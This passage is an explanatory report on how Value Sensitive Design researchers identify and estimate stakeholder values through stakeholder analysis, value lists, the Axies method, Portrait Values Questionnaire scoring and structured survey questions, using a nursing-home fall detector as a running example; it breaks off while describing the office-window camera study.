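# Estimating stakeholder values in Value Sensitive Design: surveys, participatory design, and photo and video prompts

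## What Value Sensitive Design is and what it means to estimate a value

Value Sensitive Design (VSD) is an approach to building technology in which designers treat human values, such as privacy, safety or autonomy, as design criteria alongside reliability and efficiency. Batya Friedman, an information scientist at the University of Washington, has developed it since the 1990s with the psychologist Peter Kahn, the computer scientist Alan Borning and other colleagues. Its practitioners consider both direct stakeholders, who use a technology, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it, such as a visitor who walks past a security camera. Much of the practical work is finding out what these people value, and how much.

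In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) trace the method to a 1992 paper in which Friedman and Kahn analysed human agency and responsible computer system design. The paper ended by calling for empirical research on people's moral psychology. Friedman introduced the name in a 1996 magazine article. In 1999 Friedman and Kahn joined Borning in Seattle, where the three founded a laboratory. That same year, five researchers met in Washington, DC, to set a research agenda. A second workshop, in 2000, drew nearly thirty people from fields including philosophy, computer security and participatory design (in which the people affected by a product help to design it). The approach is still growing. The Value Sensitive Design Lab announced a second edition of the book in 2026, with 22 methods, and Cociancig and Heuer (2026) reviewed how researchers apply the approach to AI in *Toward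 a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*.

Designers make value judgements whether or not they notice. *Elicitation of situated values* (Pommeranz, Detweiler and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of software that looks for diseased cells in medical images. The software misses some diseased cells and flags some healthy ones, and the designer usually sets the threshold that trades one error against the other. Designers with different values would set it differently, and their choice would affect patients. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2006) describes a similar choice in office video systems. Some systems show colleagues a blurred view of each other's rooms, which favours privacy, and others show a clear view, which favours knowing who is around.

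### Three kinds of investigation

VSD projects combine conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In a conceptual investigation, the team works out, mostly by analysis, who the stakeholders are, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In an empirical investigation, it studies what people think and do, and how they weigh one value against another. In a technical investigation, it studies or builds the technology and looks at which values its mechanisms help or hinder.

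An early project on browser cookies used all three. Cookies are small records that a website stores through a visitor's browser, and around 2000 most users had little idea this was happening. Friedman, Kahn and Borning recount that Friedman and her colleagues, including the computer scientist Edward Felten, began with the concept of informed consent. Drawing on the ethics of research with human subjects, they split it into five criteria. "Informed" requires disclosure of the likely benefits and harms, and comprehension of what is disclosed. "Consent" requires voluntariness, competence, and a clear opportunity to agree or decline.

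The team used these criteria in a technical investigation of existing browsers, reviewing five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, starting in 1995. Over that period cookies had become more visible, and users had gained more options for refusing them. But in 1999 the browsers still gave no information about the harms and benefits of a particular cookie, and a newly installed browser still accepted every cookie without notifying the user, as in 1995. So the team redesigned the Mozilla browser. Each new cookie now produced a coloured entry in a sidebar, red for third-party cookies and green for the rest, and clicking the entry opened a tool for managing that cookie.

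The team did the empirical part while building the design. Evaluations of the design revealed a problem that the original analysis had missed. People who face too many requests for consent grow numb to them, and then accept or decline by rote, even when the stakes are high. The team therefore added a further criterion, minimal distraction, to the definition of informed consent with which the project began.

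The founders mean this kind of loop when they call the method iterative. It seems to be rarer in practice than in the handbook. In *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, Winkler and Spiekermann (2018) reviewed 219 papers from 1996 to 2016 and found only 17 that developed a technology with all three investigations. Four of those 17 reported going back and forth between the investigations. Sixteen began with the conceptual work, but seven of the projects then went straight to the technology and checked the values with people only afterwards. The approach prescribes no order, though Winkler and Spiekermann advise teams with time for only one pass to study people before building.

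Van Grondelle, Smit and colleagues (2026) say in *Practitioner-oriented Conceptualization of the three VSD Investigation Types* that practitioners also have trouble telling the investigations apart. VSD's founders distinguish them by what each one studies. Watching how people react to a cookie sidebar is empirical, even though it involves software, because it studies the people.

### Values, value preferences and situated values

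The definition of a value has narrowed. In 2006, Friedman, Kahn and Borning defined a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", and their examples included friendship, clean air and morning tea. By 2017, the working definition in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning) focused on ethics and morality. The narrower definition is more useful to a designer, because the broad one gives a taste for tea the same standing as a wish not to be filmed in the bathroom. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI*, a paper on care robots for the elderly, also separates values from mere preferences, though it grants that preferences matter to design decisions too.

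Researchers also use the term "value preferences" for a different concept, the order of importance that a person gives to a set of values in a given context. Some papers call this her value system. The order can change with the context. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri et al., 2023) gives the example of someone who generally puts freedom above safety but reverses the order during a pandemic.

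A situated value is a value as it applies in a specific real situation. Pommeranz and colleagues describe a worker who says it is important to be allowed to work from home. Asked why, she might say that she likes to decide for herself where she works, and asked why again, that she wants to govern herself. She is describing autonomy as it applies to her job, though she never uses the word. If a researcher had given her a list of abstract values instead, she might have ticked "autonomy", and the researcher would have learned nothing about home working.

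Psychologists often define values as abstract motives that hold across contexts and over time. Pommeranz and colleagues accept that values are abstract, but argue that a general conception of what is good has to become concrete before it can guide a decision, and that the same value can play different roles in different situations. Privacy, for example, can be a stable value even if its weight changes from room to room, so one questionnaire would not be enough for every project.

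### The fall detector

Their main example is a system that supports elderly people in nursing homes, for instance by detecting that someone has fallen and cannot get up. The developers had identified privacy as a value, so instead of using live camera images they built a virtual model of the room that caretakers or family members could watch.

The team had learned that she values privacy, as nearly any resident would. This was useful because it steered them away from the cameras, but it leaves most of the design open. They still have to decide whether the model should show her posture or only that she is in the room, whether it should run all the time or switch on after a suspected fall, and whether her son may watch or only the night nurse. Each choice trades some privacy for some safety, and Pommeranz and colleagues note that an elderly person might well be willing to make such a trade.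 To decide, the team needs to know how much privacy she would give up for safety in this room, with these people watching.

Two residents who both call privacy "very important" may still disagree about the sensor. One may have lain on the bathroom floor for three hours last winter and want it on day and night, while the other may never have fallen and see less need for it. Even a full ranking of their values would not be enough, because it shows which value comes first but not how much of the second a person would give up for a little more of the first. For example, a resident may rank safety above privacy and still not agree to be watched in the shower.

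The developers had also overlooked the moral burden on people who can watch the resident at all times. A daughter who could have looked at the screen but didn't may blame herself for the resident's fall. No question about the resident's privacy would have revealed this burden. The value at stake is the daughter's, and the team had to find out that it existed before they could estimate it.

### Identifying, estimating and aggregating

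Liscio and colleagues distinguish three tasks that are easily confused. They write about artificial agents meant to act in line with human values, but the distinction applies to any design project.

Value identification means finding out which values are relevant to a decision and listing them. For the nursing home, the list might contain privacy, safety, and freedom from the burden of constant watching. General lists exist, such as Friedman and colleagues' list of values "with ethical import" for system design, but Liscio and colleagues consider lists of basic human values too generic for most practical uses.

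Value estimation means finding out how much each value on the list matters to a particular person. The result is that person's value preferences, which researchers usually write down as a ranking.

Value aggregation means combining many people's preferences into one result for the group, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the data. Suppose five residents rate how much weight privacy should get against safety on a scale from 0 to 10. Four answer 2 and one answers 10. A utilitarian rule, as Liscio and colleagues use the term, picks the consensus closest to the majority, which is 2. An egalitarian rule minimizes the distance to the person furthest from the consensus, which gives 6, a number no resident chose. Liscio and colleagues warn that when people fall into clusters, a single consensus may represent none of them, and it may be better to report several. They also warn that the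 egalitarian rule is sensitive to misreporting. If the fifth resident really meant 4, the egalitarian result drops from 6 to 3, while the utilitarian one stays at 2.

The tasks should be kept apart because they go wrong in different ways and need different fixes. Liscio and colleagues imagine a citizen, Amber, whose estimated preferences differ noticeably from those of her society. The list of values may have lacked one that she holds, which more careful estimation can't recover. The researchers may have misread her behaviour. Or she may deny that she differs from the others at all, in which case the researchers need to re-examine the aggregation.

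One difficulty specific to estimation is deciding what to count as evidence. Liscio and colleagues argue that direct questions often get incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match what people do, so they would rather infer preferences from actions. But actions are ambiguous. A resident who unplugs the detector may be defending her privacy, or she may want to stop it from beeping. Liscio and colleagues therefore also want the reasons people give for their actions. They think people often need help to reflect before they can give those reasons, since much of our valuing is implicit.

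Even a perfect estimate would only describe what a person values, and Friedman, Kahn and Borning hold that "is" does not imply "ought". If every resident ranked privacy last, the nursing home would learn something important about its residents, but it would still have to decide whether filming them is acceptable.

### No fixed instrument

VSD leaves researchers free to choose how they estimate values. Friedman, Kahn and Borning allow the empirical investigation to draw on the entire range of social-science methods, including observation, interviews, surveys, experiments, documents, and measurements of behaviour and physiology. According to the 2017 survey by Friedman, Hendry and Borning, researchers took over familiar methods where they could, such as semi-structured interviews from the social sciences and workshop formats from participatory design. They adapted other methods, and invented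 new ones when nothing suitable existed.

The 17 projects that Winkler and Spiekermann reviewed show the same freedom in their empirical work. Three used semi-structured interviews, three used a survey, and four combined the two. The other seven used formats such as prototypes, focus groups, field experiments and co-design workshops. A team that combines a survey with participatory design is therefore using two established methods without a set protocol, so it has to justify the combination by what it needs to know. It also has to describe what it did in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work, which only 11 of the 17 projects did.

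Researchers mostly estimate values with three families of methods, each of which produces a different kind of result. A questionnaire produces scores that researchers can compare, since every resident of the nursing home, and of ten other homes, can rate the same statements about privacy and safety. The usual complaint, which Liscio and colleagues repeat, is that these scores aren't tied to any context.

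A participatory design session produces a shared design. Residents, nurses and relatives might together sketch a fall detector that shows nothing until someone falls. The sketch is a compromise that the participants could accept, and it may include an option that no questionnaire offered. It is harder to tell from the sketch how much each person gave up.

Photographs and videos prompt people to describe a situation. A resident who looks at a picture of her own corridor, or of a nurse in front of a monitor, can explain what would and wouldn't bother her there. Her answer is tied to a place, and an interviewer can keep asking why. But this requires an interviewer, and Liscio and colleagues argue that the need for human moderation limits how many people VSD methods can reach.

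## Decide whose values to estimate and which values to ask about

The developers of the nursing-home fall detector considered the resident's privacy but missed the burden on a daughter who could watch her at any hour. A team can make this kind of mistake before it starts collecting data, by omitting a person it should study or a value it should ask about. VSD practitioners use a procedure called stakeholder analysis to decide whom to study. They can take the values from a published list or look for them in the field, and they disagree about which is better.

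### Listing the stakeholders

Friedman and colleagues advise teams to first list everyone the technology might reasonably affect, then correct the list by talking to people. Direct stakeholders are usually easy to name, but indirect ones are harder because the technology's effects spread. Friedman, Kahn and Borning concede that for some designs one could probably count every human being as an indirect stakeholder. The usual rule of thumb is to start with a broad list, then give priority to people who are strongly affected and to large groups who are somewhat affected.

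The team gives a reason for each group it includes or leaves out. This requires clear definitions, and the awkward cases are worth working through. Friedman, Kahn and Borning class patients as indirect stakeholders of computerized medical records because the users are doctors, nurses, hospitals and insurers. By the same reasoning, a nursing-home resident who never touches the fall detector is an indirect stakeholder, even though the system exists to look after her. One person can also be both a direct and an indirect stakeholder. A planner who simulates a new road uses the software directly, and if she lives nearby, the road will also affect her.

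The labels "direct" and "indirect" stakeholder don't show how much power a person has. Assembly-line workers may use a system every day and have no control over it, so Friedman and colleagues want teams to make speaking up as safe as possible for such people. For example, a night nurse who dislikes the fall detector may not say so in front of her manager.

One early project shows what researchers can learn from indirect stakeholders. Kahn, Friedman and others covered an office window with a large screen that showed a live view of the plaza outside, to find out whether a digital view does office workers as much good as a real one. The workers were the direct stakeholders. But the camera also filmed everyone who crossed the plaza, without their knowledge, so the researchers surveyed 750 passers-by and interviewed another 30. More women than men were concerned about their privacy, whether the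 pictures went to a nearby office or to Tokyo, and whether one person or millions would see them.

The researchers also asked the people in the office some of the same questions. Men who had walked through the plaza worried more about where the images might appear than men who had watched the screen. Women's answers did not differ between the two groups. If the team had questioned only the office workers, it would have underestimated how much men mind being filmed.

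For each remaining group, the team writes down the likely benefits and harms. Friedman, Kahn and Borning warn that children and some elderly people may have trouble judging a technology's effects, so they need representatives from their own group or, failing that, advocates. They also warn that personas, the invented users many designers work with, tend to turn into stereotypes. A persona also usually represents a single user group, while a real person may belong to several.

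Finally, the team maps each benefit and harm onto values. Sometimes this is immediate, since an invasion of privacy is a harm to privacy. In other cases one benefit involves several values. If a robot gives someone companionship, that bears on her psychological welfare, but Friedman and colleagues think it may also bear on accountability, identity and moral personhood. For the fall detector, part of an analysis might look like this:

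| Group | Reason to include or leave out | Possible benefit | Possible harm | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | The system observes her | Faster help after a fall | Strangers see her undressed | Welfare, privacy |
| Night nurse | Answers the alarms | Fewer rounds | Blame for a missed alarm | Accountability |
| Daughter | Can watch from home | Reassurance | Guilt when she looks away | Calmness, welfare |
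| Visitor | The sensor records him too | None | Others learn whom he visits | Privacy, consent |
| People next door | Left out: the sensor does not reach them | None | None | None |

Cociancig and Heuer found that 34 of the 37 AI projects they reviewed included a conceptual investigation, which is where stakeholder analysis usually happens, but the projects rarely explained how they did the analysis. Without that explanation, readers can't tell whether a group is missing for a good reason or because nobody thought of it. Friedman and colleagues themselves say that Value Sensitive Design needs better ways to rank indirect stakeholders and to justify setting some aside.

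### Value source analysis and UrbanSim

Value source analysis distinguishes three sets of values that can end up in a design: the values the project has explicitly committed to, the designers' personal values, and the values of the various stakeholders.

The standard example is UrbanSim, a simulation that Paul Waddell, Alan Borning and their colleagues built to predict how a city region will develop over twenty years or more under different policies. Planners and residents use such predictions to argue about rail lines, motorways and limits on growth. Some of them want walkable neighbourhoods and open space, while others want room for businesses, affordable housing, short commutes or less government.

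According to Friedman, Kahn and Borning, the team committed the project to fairness (freedom from bias), accountability and democracy rather than trying to settle these disputes. It took democracy to mean that the model should not favour or rule out anyone's values in advance. The designers' own values leaned towards protecting the environment, so they scheduled regular design reviews to check that they were treating economic development even-handedly, as the project had promised.

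The distinction also affected the software. In *Informing public deliberation*, Borning, Friedman and colleagues (2005) worked on the simulation's indicators, the figures that report its main results, such as the acres of rural land converted to urban use each year. The interface groups indicators under economic, environmental and social values, and each user picks the ones that matter to her. Some users cared about walking, which the simulation could model only on a finer spatial grid than driving requires. Skipping this work as a special interest of a few users would have made the simulation favour driving, against the project's commitment to fairness.

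Borning and Michael Muller complained in 2012 that VSD researchers often leave their own values out of their papers, and so claim more impartiality than they have. *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* (Jacobs and Huldtgren, 2018) repeats the complaint. Friedman and colleagues now recommend that researchers describe their own backgrounds. They quote a project on the Rwanda tribunal whose members stated their professions, experience in the region and independence from the Rwandan government and the United Nations.

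### Two ready-made lists

Once the team knows whose values it wants, it needs to know which values to look for. Friedman and Kahn compiled the list that VSD projects know best. It contains twelve values "with ethical import" that system design often affects:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Human welfare | Physical, material and psychological well-being |
| Ownership and property | The right to possess, use, manage, profit from and bequeath an object or information |
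| Privacy | A person's claim to decide what others may learn about them |
| Freedom from bias | The absence of systematic unfairness to individuals or groups |
| Universal usability | Everyone can use the technology successfully |
| Trust | Expectations between people who can show goodwill, feel vulnerable and experience betrayal |
| Autonomy | The ability to decide, plan and act towards one's own goals |
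| Informed consent | Voluntary agreement by a competent person who understands what she agrees to |
| Accountability | The possibility of tracing an action to whoever is responsible |
| Identity | A person's understanding of who they are over time |
| Calmness | A peaceful and composed state of mind |
| Environmental sustainability | Meeting present needs without compromising future generations |

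Friedman and her colleagues later added a thirteenth value, courtesy. They describe the list as a heuristic and admit that it is incomplete and that some entries overlap. Most entries come from deontology (the ethics of duties and rights) and consequentialism (the ethics of outcomes). They chose the others for their relevance to system design.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz drew up a different kind of list, of ten basic values that are meant to describe what motivates people in any culture:

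| Value | Underlying goal |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking social expectations |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
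| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as conformity and tradition, go together easily, while values on opposite sides, such as conformity and self-direction, tend to conflict. Researchers have developed questionnaires to measure these values, so the list suits anyone who wants scores. But it has no entry for privacy. A team that used it for the fall detector would have to classify a resident's wish not to be seen under self-direction or security, and would lose the information it needed about privacy. Friedman and Kahn's list, in turn, has no entry for pleasure.

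### Should field work come first?

Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche criticised VSD's reliance on a list of values in *Values as Lived Experience* (2009). A researcher who arrives with twelve values in mind will sort what people tell her into those twelve. If a remark fits none of them, she may put it in the closest one or not notice it. She then reports that people hold the values on the list, which makes the list look complete. VSD's usual order of work makes this worse, because a team that begins with the conceptual investigation has its categories ready before it meets any stakeholders.

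Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche therefore wanted researchers to start with field work, collecting local expressions of what matters to people, and only then work out which values those expressions involve. They illustrated this approach with three studies that used photographs.

The daughter's guilt about the fall detector fits their argument. Someone who heard about it could classify it as a matter of human welfare, but seeing "human welfare" on a list would be unlikely to have led anyone to look for it.

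Friedman and colleagues accept part of the criticism, agreeing that people can misuse a list to favour some values over others that are equally important. But they think a list gets designers to the relevant values faster and helps legitimise the inquiry where nobody has done one before. For example, an engineer who wants to spend two weeks on privacy can use the list to show her manager that privacy is a recognised concern in system design.

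A list also helps researchers avoid omissions, since people don't complain about things they don't know about. In the browser project, users who didn't know about cookies would have been unlikely to mention consent to them in an interview, even in response to open-ended questions.

Friedman, Kahn and Borning imagine an elderly person who doesn't mind her family knowing that she has visitors, but doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. She mentions a new friend only when the interviewer asks "why" again. An interviewer working from a list of values might have ticked "privacy" and moved on, but one without a list might also have stopped too early.

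Cociancig and Heuer report that most AI projects that identified values in a conceptual investigation took them from published work. Some then used focus groups, workshops or interviews to ask stakeholders whether the values were relevant. These checks are a weak test of Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche's worry, because a participant who agrees that privacy matters may still not mention a value the researchers forgot. A team could instead hold its first interviews without a list, then go through the twelve values to see which ones nobody had mentioned.

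### Axies: deriving a list from what people wrote

Interviews take time, and some projects already have thousands of written comments from the people concerned. *What Values should an Agent Align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues) presents a method called Axies (Greek for "values") that turns such comments into a list of values for one context. Software selects the comments for people to read and interpret.

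In the first phase, exploration, each annotator works alone, reading one comment at a time and considering which values underlie it. For example, one Dutch citizen wrote during the pandemic that "loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona", which might lead an annotator to add the value "mental health" to her list, with the keyword "loneliness". She can revise earlier entries, and she stops when new comments no longer change the list.

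The software tries to show her something new each time. It represents every comment, and every value she has added, as a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For each unread comment *o* it computes

d(o) = the smallest distance between *o* and anything in *S*,

where *S* contains the comments that her group has already seen and the values that she has already added. She then gets the comment with the largest d(o). This lets a small group cover a wide range of opinions without reading them all.

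In the second phase, consolidation, the annotators merge their lists. The software presents the two most similar values first, and the group decides whether to merge them, reword them or leave them alone. Finally, they check each value against Schwartz's definition of a value and write a sentence on what someone who holds it wants to achieve.

Liscio and colleagues tested Axies on 59,461 comments about lifting COVID-19 restrictions and 3,221 about energy policy in the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, all from Dutch surveys in spring 2020. Two groups of three values researchers each produced one list of values per topic. Exploration took a little over an hour per person and consolidation just under two hours, so each list took about nine person-hours. The energy lists included "landscape preservation" and "energy independence", which no general list of values contains.

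Two graduate students with a background in technology policy then rated how much it would help a policy maker to know citizens' preferences about each value. Without knowing which list a value came from, they rated the Axies values for a topic higher than Schwartz's, and the gap was larger for energy than for COVID-19. Liscio and colleagues suggest the gap was smaller for COVID-19 because the pandemic affected so much of life that general values suited it fairly well.

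The researchers also recruited 72 people online to judge the lists and to label 100 comments per topic with values. They found Schwartz's values clearer than the energy values, but when labelling comments, they used the Axies values more often and agreed with each other more. Agreement was low with every list, and on average poor with Schwartz's. So people can find a value easy to understand and still have trouble recognising it in a comment.

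It is less clear whether a different group would produce the same list. For COVID-19, one group listed "nuclear family" and "feasibility", and the other listed "belonging to a group" and "acceptance of misbehavior". Liscio and colleagues call the lists consistent because every value in one overlapped with at least one value in the other. But they counted two values as overlapping if people had labelled even one comment with both.

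Axies partly does what Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche wanted, since its values come from what stakeholders said, but it doesn't remove the researchers' preconceptions. All six annotators studied values for a living, were highly educated, lived in the Netherlands and were between 20 and 35. They also couldn't ask commenters what they meant. The list can only reflect people who wrote comments. Liscio and colleagues note that values drawn from residents' comments may not be adequate for healthcare providers, so a team still needs a stakeholder analysis to see who is missing from its data.

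### What people value and what a design should serve

Suppose the nursing home learns that many relatives value being able to look in on a resident without her knowing. An accurate estimate of the relatives' values would give this a high weight, but that weight wouldn't justify a hidden camera.

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2010 that VSD has no method for "distinguishing genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims". Jacobs and Huldtgren agree, and say that VSD risks the naturalistic fallacy, which here means inferring what people should value from what they do value. They especially criticize the idea, which VSD's founders held for a time, that some values are universal and that this can guide design.

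They want VSD teams to adopt an ethical theory and say which one. They recommend a mid-level theory, such as the one Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed for medicine, which works with respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. They doubt that grand principles such as "maximise utility" would help much, because these are too abstract to settle most design questions. They also find reasoning from case to case unsatisfactory, because deciding which cases are alike requires some principle. People who disagree about the foundations of ethics can often agree on mid-level principles, and a team can make these specific enough to act on. For the fall detector, respect for autonomy might become "no live images unless the resident has agreed to them".

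Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge that people rank and balance the four principles differently. Two ethicists who accept all four could still disagree about a sensor in the bathroom. But they would have to give reasons that others can examine, which a tally of preferences does not provide.

Some of VSD's defenders answer by distinguishing values from mere preferences, but this doesn't help a researcher decide which of the two a relative has just expressed. Friedman and Hendry have a better reply, which Cociancig and Heuer report: moral philosophers disagree so much that VSD should let each project choose an ethical theory that suits it. Aimee van Wynsberghe, for example, chose care ethics for her work on healthcare robots. Her work shows that VSD can be combined with an ethical theory, but a team that doesn't choose one still faces the objection.

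Other researchers have built an ethical theory into the method. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* and *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, both from 2020, use the capability approach, which judges social arrangements by what people are actually able to do and be. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (Conwill, Levis and colleagues, 2025) uses virtue ethics, with virtues taken from Catholic Social Teaching. It identifies seven existing social media design patterns that uphold those virtues. In interviews that followed, 24 technology researchers and practitioners mostly agreed that the patterns fit the virtues. This approach avoids deriving values from preferences, but it gives up much of VSD's purpose, because the people interviewed could judge the patterns but had no say in which virtues the project started from.

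The objection is still current. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, a 2026 paper on assistive technology for older adults, calls it the main limitation of VSD.

UrbanSim suggests a more modest answer. Its team never relied on stakeholder values alone, but defended fairness, accountability and democracy as commitments of the project and let stakeholders' values vary within them. A nursing home could commit itself to informed consent in the same way. That would rule out the hidden camera however many relatives wanted it, and the home would have to defend the commitment by argument, because a survey could not justify it. The estimates would still matter for the remaining choices, such as whether the alarm goes to the night nurse or to the resident's son.

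## Ask people directly: questionnaires and structured questions

The cheapest way to find out what a nursing-home resident values is to ask her. A researcher can give her a general questionnaire that psychologists designed to measure anyone's values, or write new questions about the fall detector. General questionnaires have fixed scoring rules, and a team can compare its results with those from other countries. New questions have neither advantage, but the answers are about the device the team has to design.

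### Three general questionnaires

In the Rokeach Value Survey, developed by the social psychologist Milton Rokeach, respondents rank two lists of eighteen values from 1 to 18. One list contains goals in life, such as freedom and a world at peace, and the other contains ways to behave, such as being honest or ambitious. Since no two values can share a place, respondents can't call all of them very important. But a ranking doesn't show how much more important one value is than another, and respondents who care about two values equally still have to rank one above the other.

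Schwartz, who drew up the list of ten basic values, replaced ranking with rating. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate more than fifty specific values, each with a short explanation, as guiding principles in their lives. The scale runs from 7 (supremely important) down to 0 (unimportant), with −1 for values that go against what the person believes in. Ratings show how far apart values are in importance and allow ties, but if a respondent gives almost everything a 6, the designer learns very little.

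Both surveys require people to judge abstract words. Schwartz and his colleagues designed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) partly for people who find this hard, such as young adolescents. The respondent reads short descriptions of people, such as someone who likes to make her own decisions, and rates how similar each person is to herself on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The portraits describe what someone wants or likes, so the respondent never has to say what her values are. The original has 40 portraits. The European Social Survey, which measures attitudes, uses a version with 21.

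Psychologists have other models to choose from. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) compared seven of them in a sample of 271 students. The PVQ matters most here because researchers have tested it across contexts and against photographs.

### Scoring the PVQ

Suppose two residents, Anna and Bea, fill in a shortened PVQ with two portraits for each of four values. They rate each portrait from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). All the ratings are invented.

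| Value | Anna's answers | Anna's average | Minus her mean (5.0) | Bea's answers | Bea's average | Minus her mean (3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 6, 6 | 6.0 | +1.0 | 4, 3 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Benevolence | 6, 5 | 5.5 | +0.5 | 3, 3 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Self-direction | 5, 5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5, 5 | 5.0 | +1.5 |
| Stimulation | 4, 3 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 3, 2 | 2.5 | −1.0 |

The researcher first averages the two answers for each value. Then she averages each person's eight answers, which gives 5.0 for Anna and 3.5 for Bea, and subtracts that mean from the person's score for each value. Anna's order is security, benevolence, self-direction, stimulation. Bea's is self-direction, security, benevolence, stimulation.

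The subtraction doesn't change how either woman's values rank, but it matters when the researcher compares the two women. Both average 5.0 on self-direction, so judging by the raw scores, they seem to care about it equally. But Anna gives high marks to most portraits, and self-direction ranks only third for her, while it is clearly first for Bea. Without the correction, differences in how people use the scale would look like differences in what they value. However, if Anna really does care more than Bea about everything, the corrected scores can't show it.

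A team also needs to know how reliable such scores are. Researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when people's answers to the portraits for one value correlate more strongly. Many want at least 0.7. Schwartz has reported an average of 0.68 for the ten PVQ values across 14 samples from seven countries, ranging from 0.47 for tradition to 0.80 for achievement. For the 21-portrait version, the average was 0.56. That is low, partly because this version has only two portraits for most values, and partly because Schwartz chose portraits that cover different aspects of a value.

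At this level of reliability, small gaps in one person's scores mean little. Suppose scores on a value have a standard deviation of 0.8 across residents (also invented). With an alpha of 0.56, the standard error of one score is 0.8 × √(1 − 0.56), or about 0.53. The standard error of the difference between two scores is about 0.75 if their errors are independent. Anna's half-point preference for security over benevolence is smaller than that, so a different pair of portraits might well have reversed it. Bea's 1.5-point preference for self-direction over security is twice the standard error, so it is less likely to be due to measurement error. Averages over a hundred residents would be much more precise than either woman's scores.

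Some of the ten values are also hard to tell apart. In *Testing the discriminant validity of Schwartz' Portrait Value Questionnaire items*, Beierlein, Davidov and colleagues (2012) examined earlier findings that three pairs of neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle correlate too highly in some of his instruments: conformity and tradition, power and achievement, and benevolence and universalism. In the European Social Survey, the problem comes partly from which portraits the survey's designers took from the longer questionnaire, and a different selection reduces it. A team shouldn't base a design decision on a difference between conformity and tradition until it has checked that its own data can distinguish the two.

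### Questions about one technology

Bea puts self-direction first, which might lead her to refuse the fall detector, or to accept it so that she can keep living without a nurse always nearby. VSD researchers therefore also write questions about the technology itself.

Value Sensitive Design interviews usually ask a two-part question. According to Friedman and colleagues, the interviewer describes a feature, asks whether it is all right or not all right, and then asks why. Researchers can count the first answers and compare them across groups. The second answer shows which value is behind the first, and can reveal that two people who both said "not all right" object to different things. The wording is simple enough that researchers have used such interviews to find out how preschool children think about a robotic dog.

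When two values conflict, the interviewer can describe two opinions, giving a reason for each so that neither sounds like the wrong answer, and ask which is closer to the respondent's own. For example, the interviewer might tell a resident that some people want their son to see the alarm because he will come quickly, while others don't because he will worry.

A single question of this kind covers one version of the technology. To find out where acceptance ends, VSD researchers use scalable information dimensions, which are series of questions that change one feature step by step, such as how precise the information is, how far away the viewer is, or how many people can see it. For the fall detector, one series could ask a resident how comfortable she would be if the night nurse could see that she is in the building, that she is in her room, that she is in the bathroom, and that she is lying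 down. A separate series would keep the information fixed and change who sees it.

Munson, Avrahami and colleagues (2011), in *Attitudes toward Online Availability of US Public Records*, used the technique on house sales and political donations. Both kinds of record had long been public in the United States, but people used to have to request them at an office, and websites had made them searchable in seconds. The team posted a four-page survey to 1,000 households in four north-western states in November 2008 and got 134 back. It included screenshots of the websites, so that respondents could see what a search looked like. They then rated their comfort with different kinds of search from 1 (not at all comfortable) to 5 (very comfortable):

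| Someone can search by | House sales | Political donations |
|---|---|---|
| State | 4.04 | 4.02 |
| City | 3.97 | 3.95 |
| Zip code | 3.91 | 3.84 |
| Neighbourhood | 3.57 | 3.23 |
| Home address | 2.84 | 2.27 |
| Last name | 2.56 | 2.78 |
| First and last name | 2.28 | 2.48 |

Respondents' comfort hardly changes from state to zip code. For donations, it then falls by more than a point and a half between zip code and home address. Asking whether donations should be searchable online would not have revealed this drop. Respondents were significantly more comfortable with searches for house sales than for donations, but only at the level of neighbourhood and home address. Munson and colleagues find this unsurprising, since a house sale is about an address. They suggest that such websites should generally avoid showing anything finer than a group of people, unless the information would then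 be useless.

A second series varied who was searching. For house sales, average comfort was 3.43 if the searcher lived in the same neighbourhood and 2.27 if the searcher lived abroad and was not a US citizen or permanent resident. A team that varied only precision would have missed that respondents also cared who was searching.

The sample was small, more than half of the respondents were 55 or older, and people who worry about public records may have been more likely to reply. Every copy of the table also listed the rows in the same order, from state down to full name, so some respondents may have lowered their rating at each step. Munson and colleagues think this is possible but unlikely. The donation ratings slightly support this view, since they go back up between home address and last name. A team that wants to rule out the effect can shuffle the rows.

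### The camera above the plaza

The study of the office screen and the plaza camera combined several of these techniques. In *The Watcher and the Watched*, Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2006) surveyed the 750 passers-by and interviewed 120 other people, 30 in the plaza and 90 in the office.

The passers-by first read that a camera was pointing at the fountain, that an office nearby was showing the picture live, and that faces were recognisable. They said whether they were surprised, and circled any of twelve words (four positive, four neutral, four negative) that fitted how they felt. Privacy first came up in the next question, which was whether the display violated theirs. They then read two opinions, one that there was no problem because anyone can see you in a public place, and another that it was troubling because you can't see who is watching and don't even know that a camera is filming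 you. Finally, they marked seven possible displays as "all right" or "not all right".

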